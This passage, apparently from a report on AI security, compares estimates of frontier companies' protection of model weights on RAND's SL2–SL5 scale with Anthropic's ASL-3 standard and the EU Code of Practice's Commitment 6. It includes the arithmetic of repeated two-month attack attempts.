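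The choice of period makes a large difference. In an online discussion of security against states, one participant took SL5 to mean roughly an 80–90% chance of holding out for two years against one of China's highest-priority cyber operations. Dean's 95% sounds stricter, but two years contain 12 two-month periods. If an attacker tries once in each, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 12 fail is:

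0.95¹² ≈ 0.54

To reach 80–90% over two years, a company would need about a 98–99% chance of stopping each two-month attempt. Another participant in the discussion doubted that RAND's measures, or any others, could achieve this. People who use the same RAND label can therefore mean quite different amounts of protection.

Dean expected the leading American companies to stay at level 2 until 2026 because they would still benefit from giving many employees access to the weights. He thought the main obstacle to level 3 was restricting high-bandwidth connections out of data centres. Anthropic announced limits of that kind in May 2025, a month after he published and sooner than he had forecast. But in the same month it excluded from ASL-3 the employees who were his reason for placing it at level 2. If he was right about them, Anthropic could have fully met ASL-3 and still been at level 2.

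Lisa Thiergart (2025) gave a slightly higher estimate in *Security*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American AI companies to be able to reach SL5. She thought most frontier companies were "just finishing SL2, getting solidly to SL3", that a few very advanced ones might be starting on some of SL4, and that others were much further behind.

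FAR.AI's page for Thiergart's talk is dated 30 May 2025, eight days after Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect. By her estimate, Anthropic's security under ASL-3 was still somewhat short of SL3 if the company was typical of those she had in mind, and past SL3 if it was one of the very advanced ones. She didn't say which it was, and she stressed that the estimate was her own and that nobody states these things publicly. She also introduced RAND's grades as "the AI security levels", which differs by one word from Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and may help to explain why people confuse the two scales.

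RAND's levels are cumulative, so a company can be doing some SL4, as Thiergart put it, without having met all of SL3's requirements. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data are the obvious example.

The two estimates are broadly consistent, but neither strongly confirms the other, because Dean relied partly on the opinions of people who attend AI security workshops and Thiergart works in the same small field. Neither published an inspection of any company's systems. AI Lab Watch argued that a company couldn't demonstrate its security level to outsiders even if it wanted to, which would make better evidence hard to get. Analysts agree more about the upper limit. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practices at frontier AI organisations don't reach SL5.

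Both estimates date from spring 2025. Anthropic has since added controls, but AI models have also become far better at hacking, so the company's position on the scale could have moved either way.

### The EU Code of Practice

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, including Anthropic, can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's Commitment 6, as METR quotes it, requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for models and their physical infrastructure, enough to keep the risks from theft and unauthorised access acceptable, but it doesn't name a RAND level. A signatory therefore has to argue that its protection is adequate for the risk, and Anthropic could make that argument for ASL-3 without claiming SL3. METR printed the commitment alongside Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, and the Future of Life Institute compared Anthropic's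 policy with the code's measure on risk thresholds, but neither cited any statement by Anthropic about how ASL-3 relates to Commitment 6.
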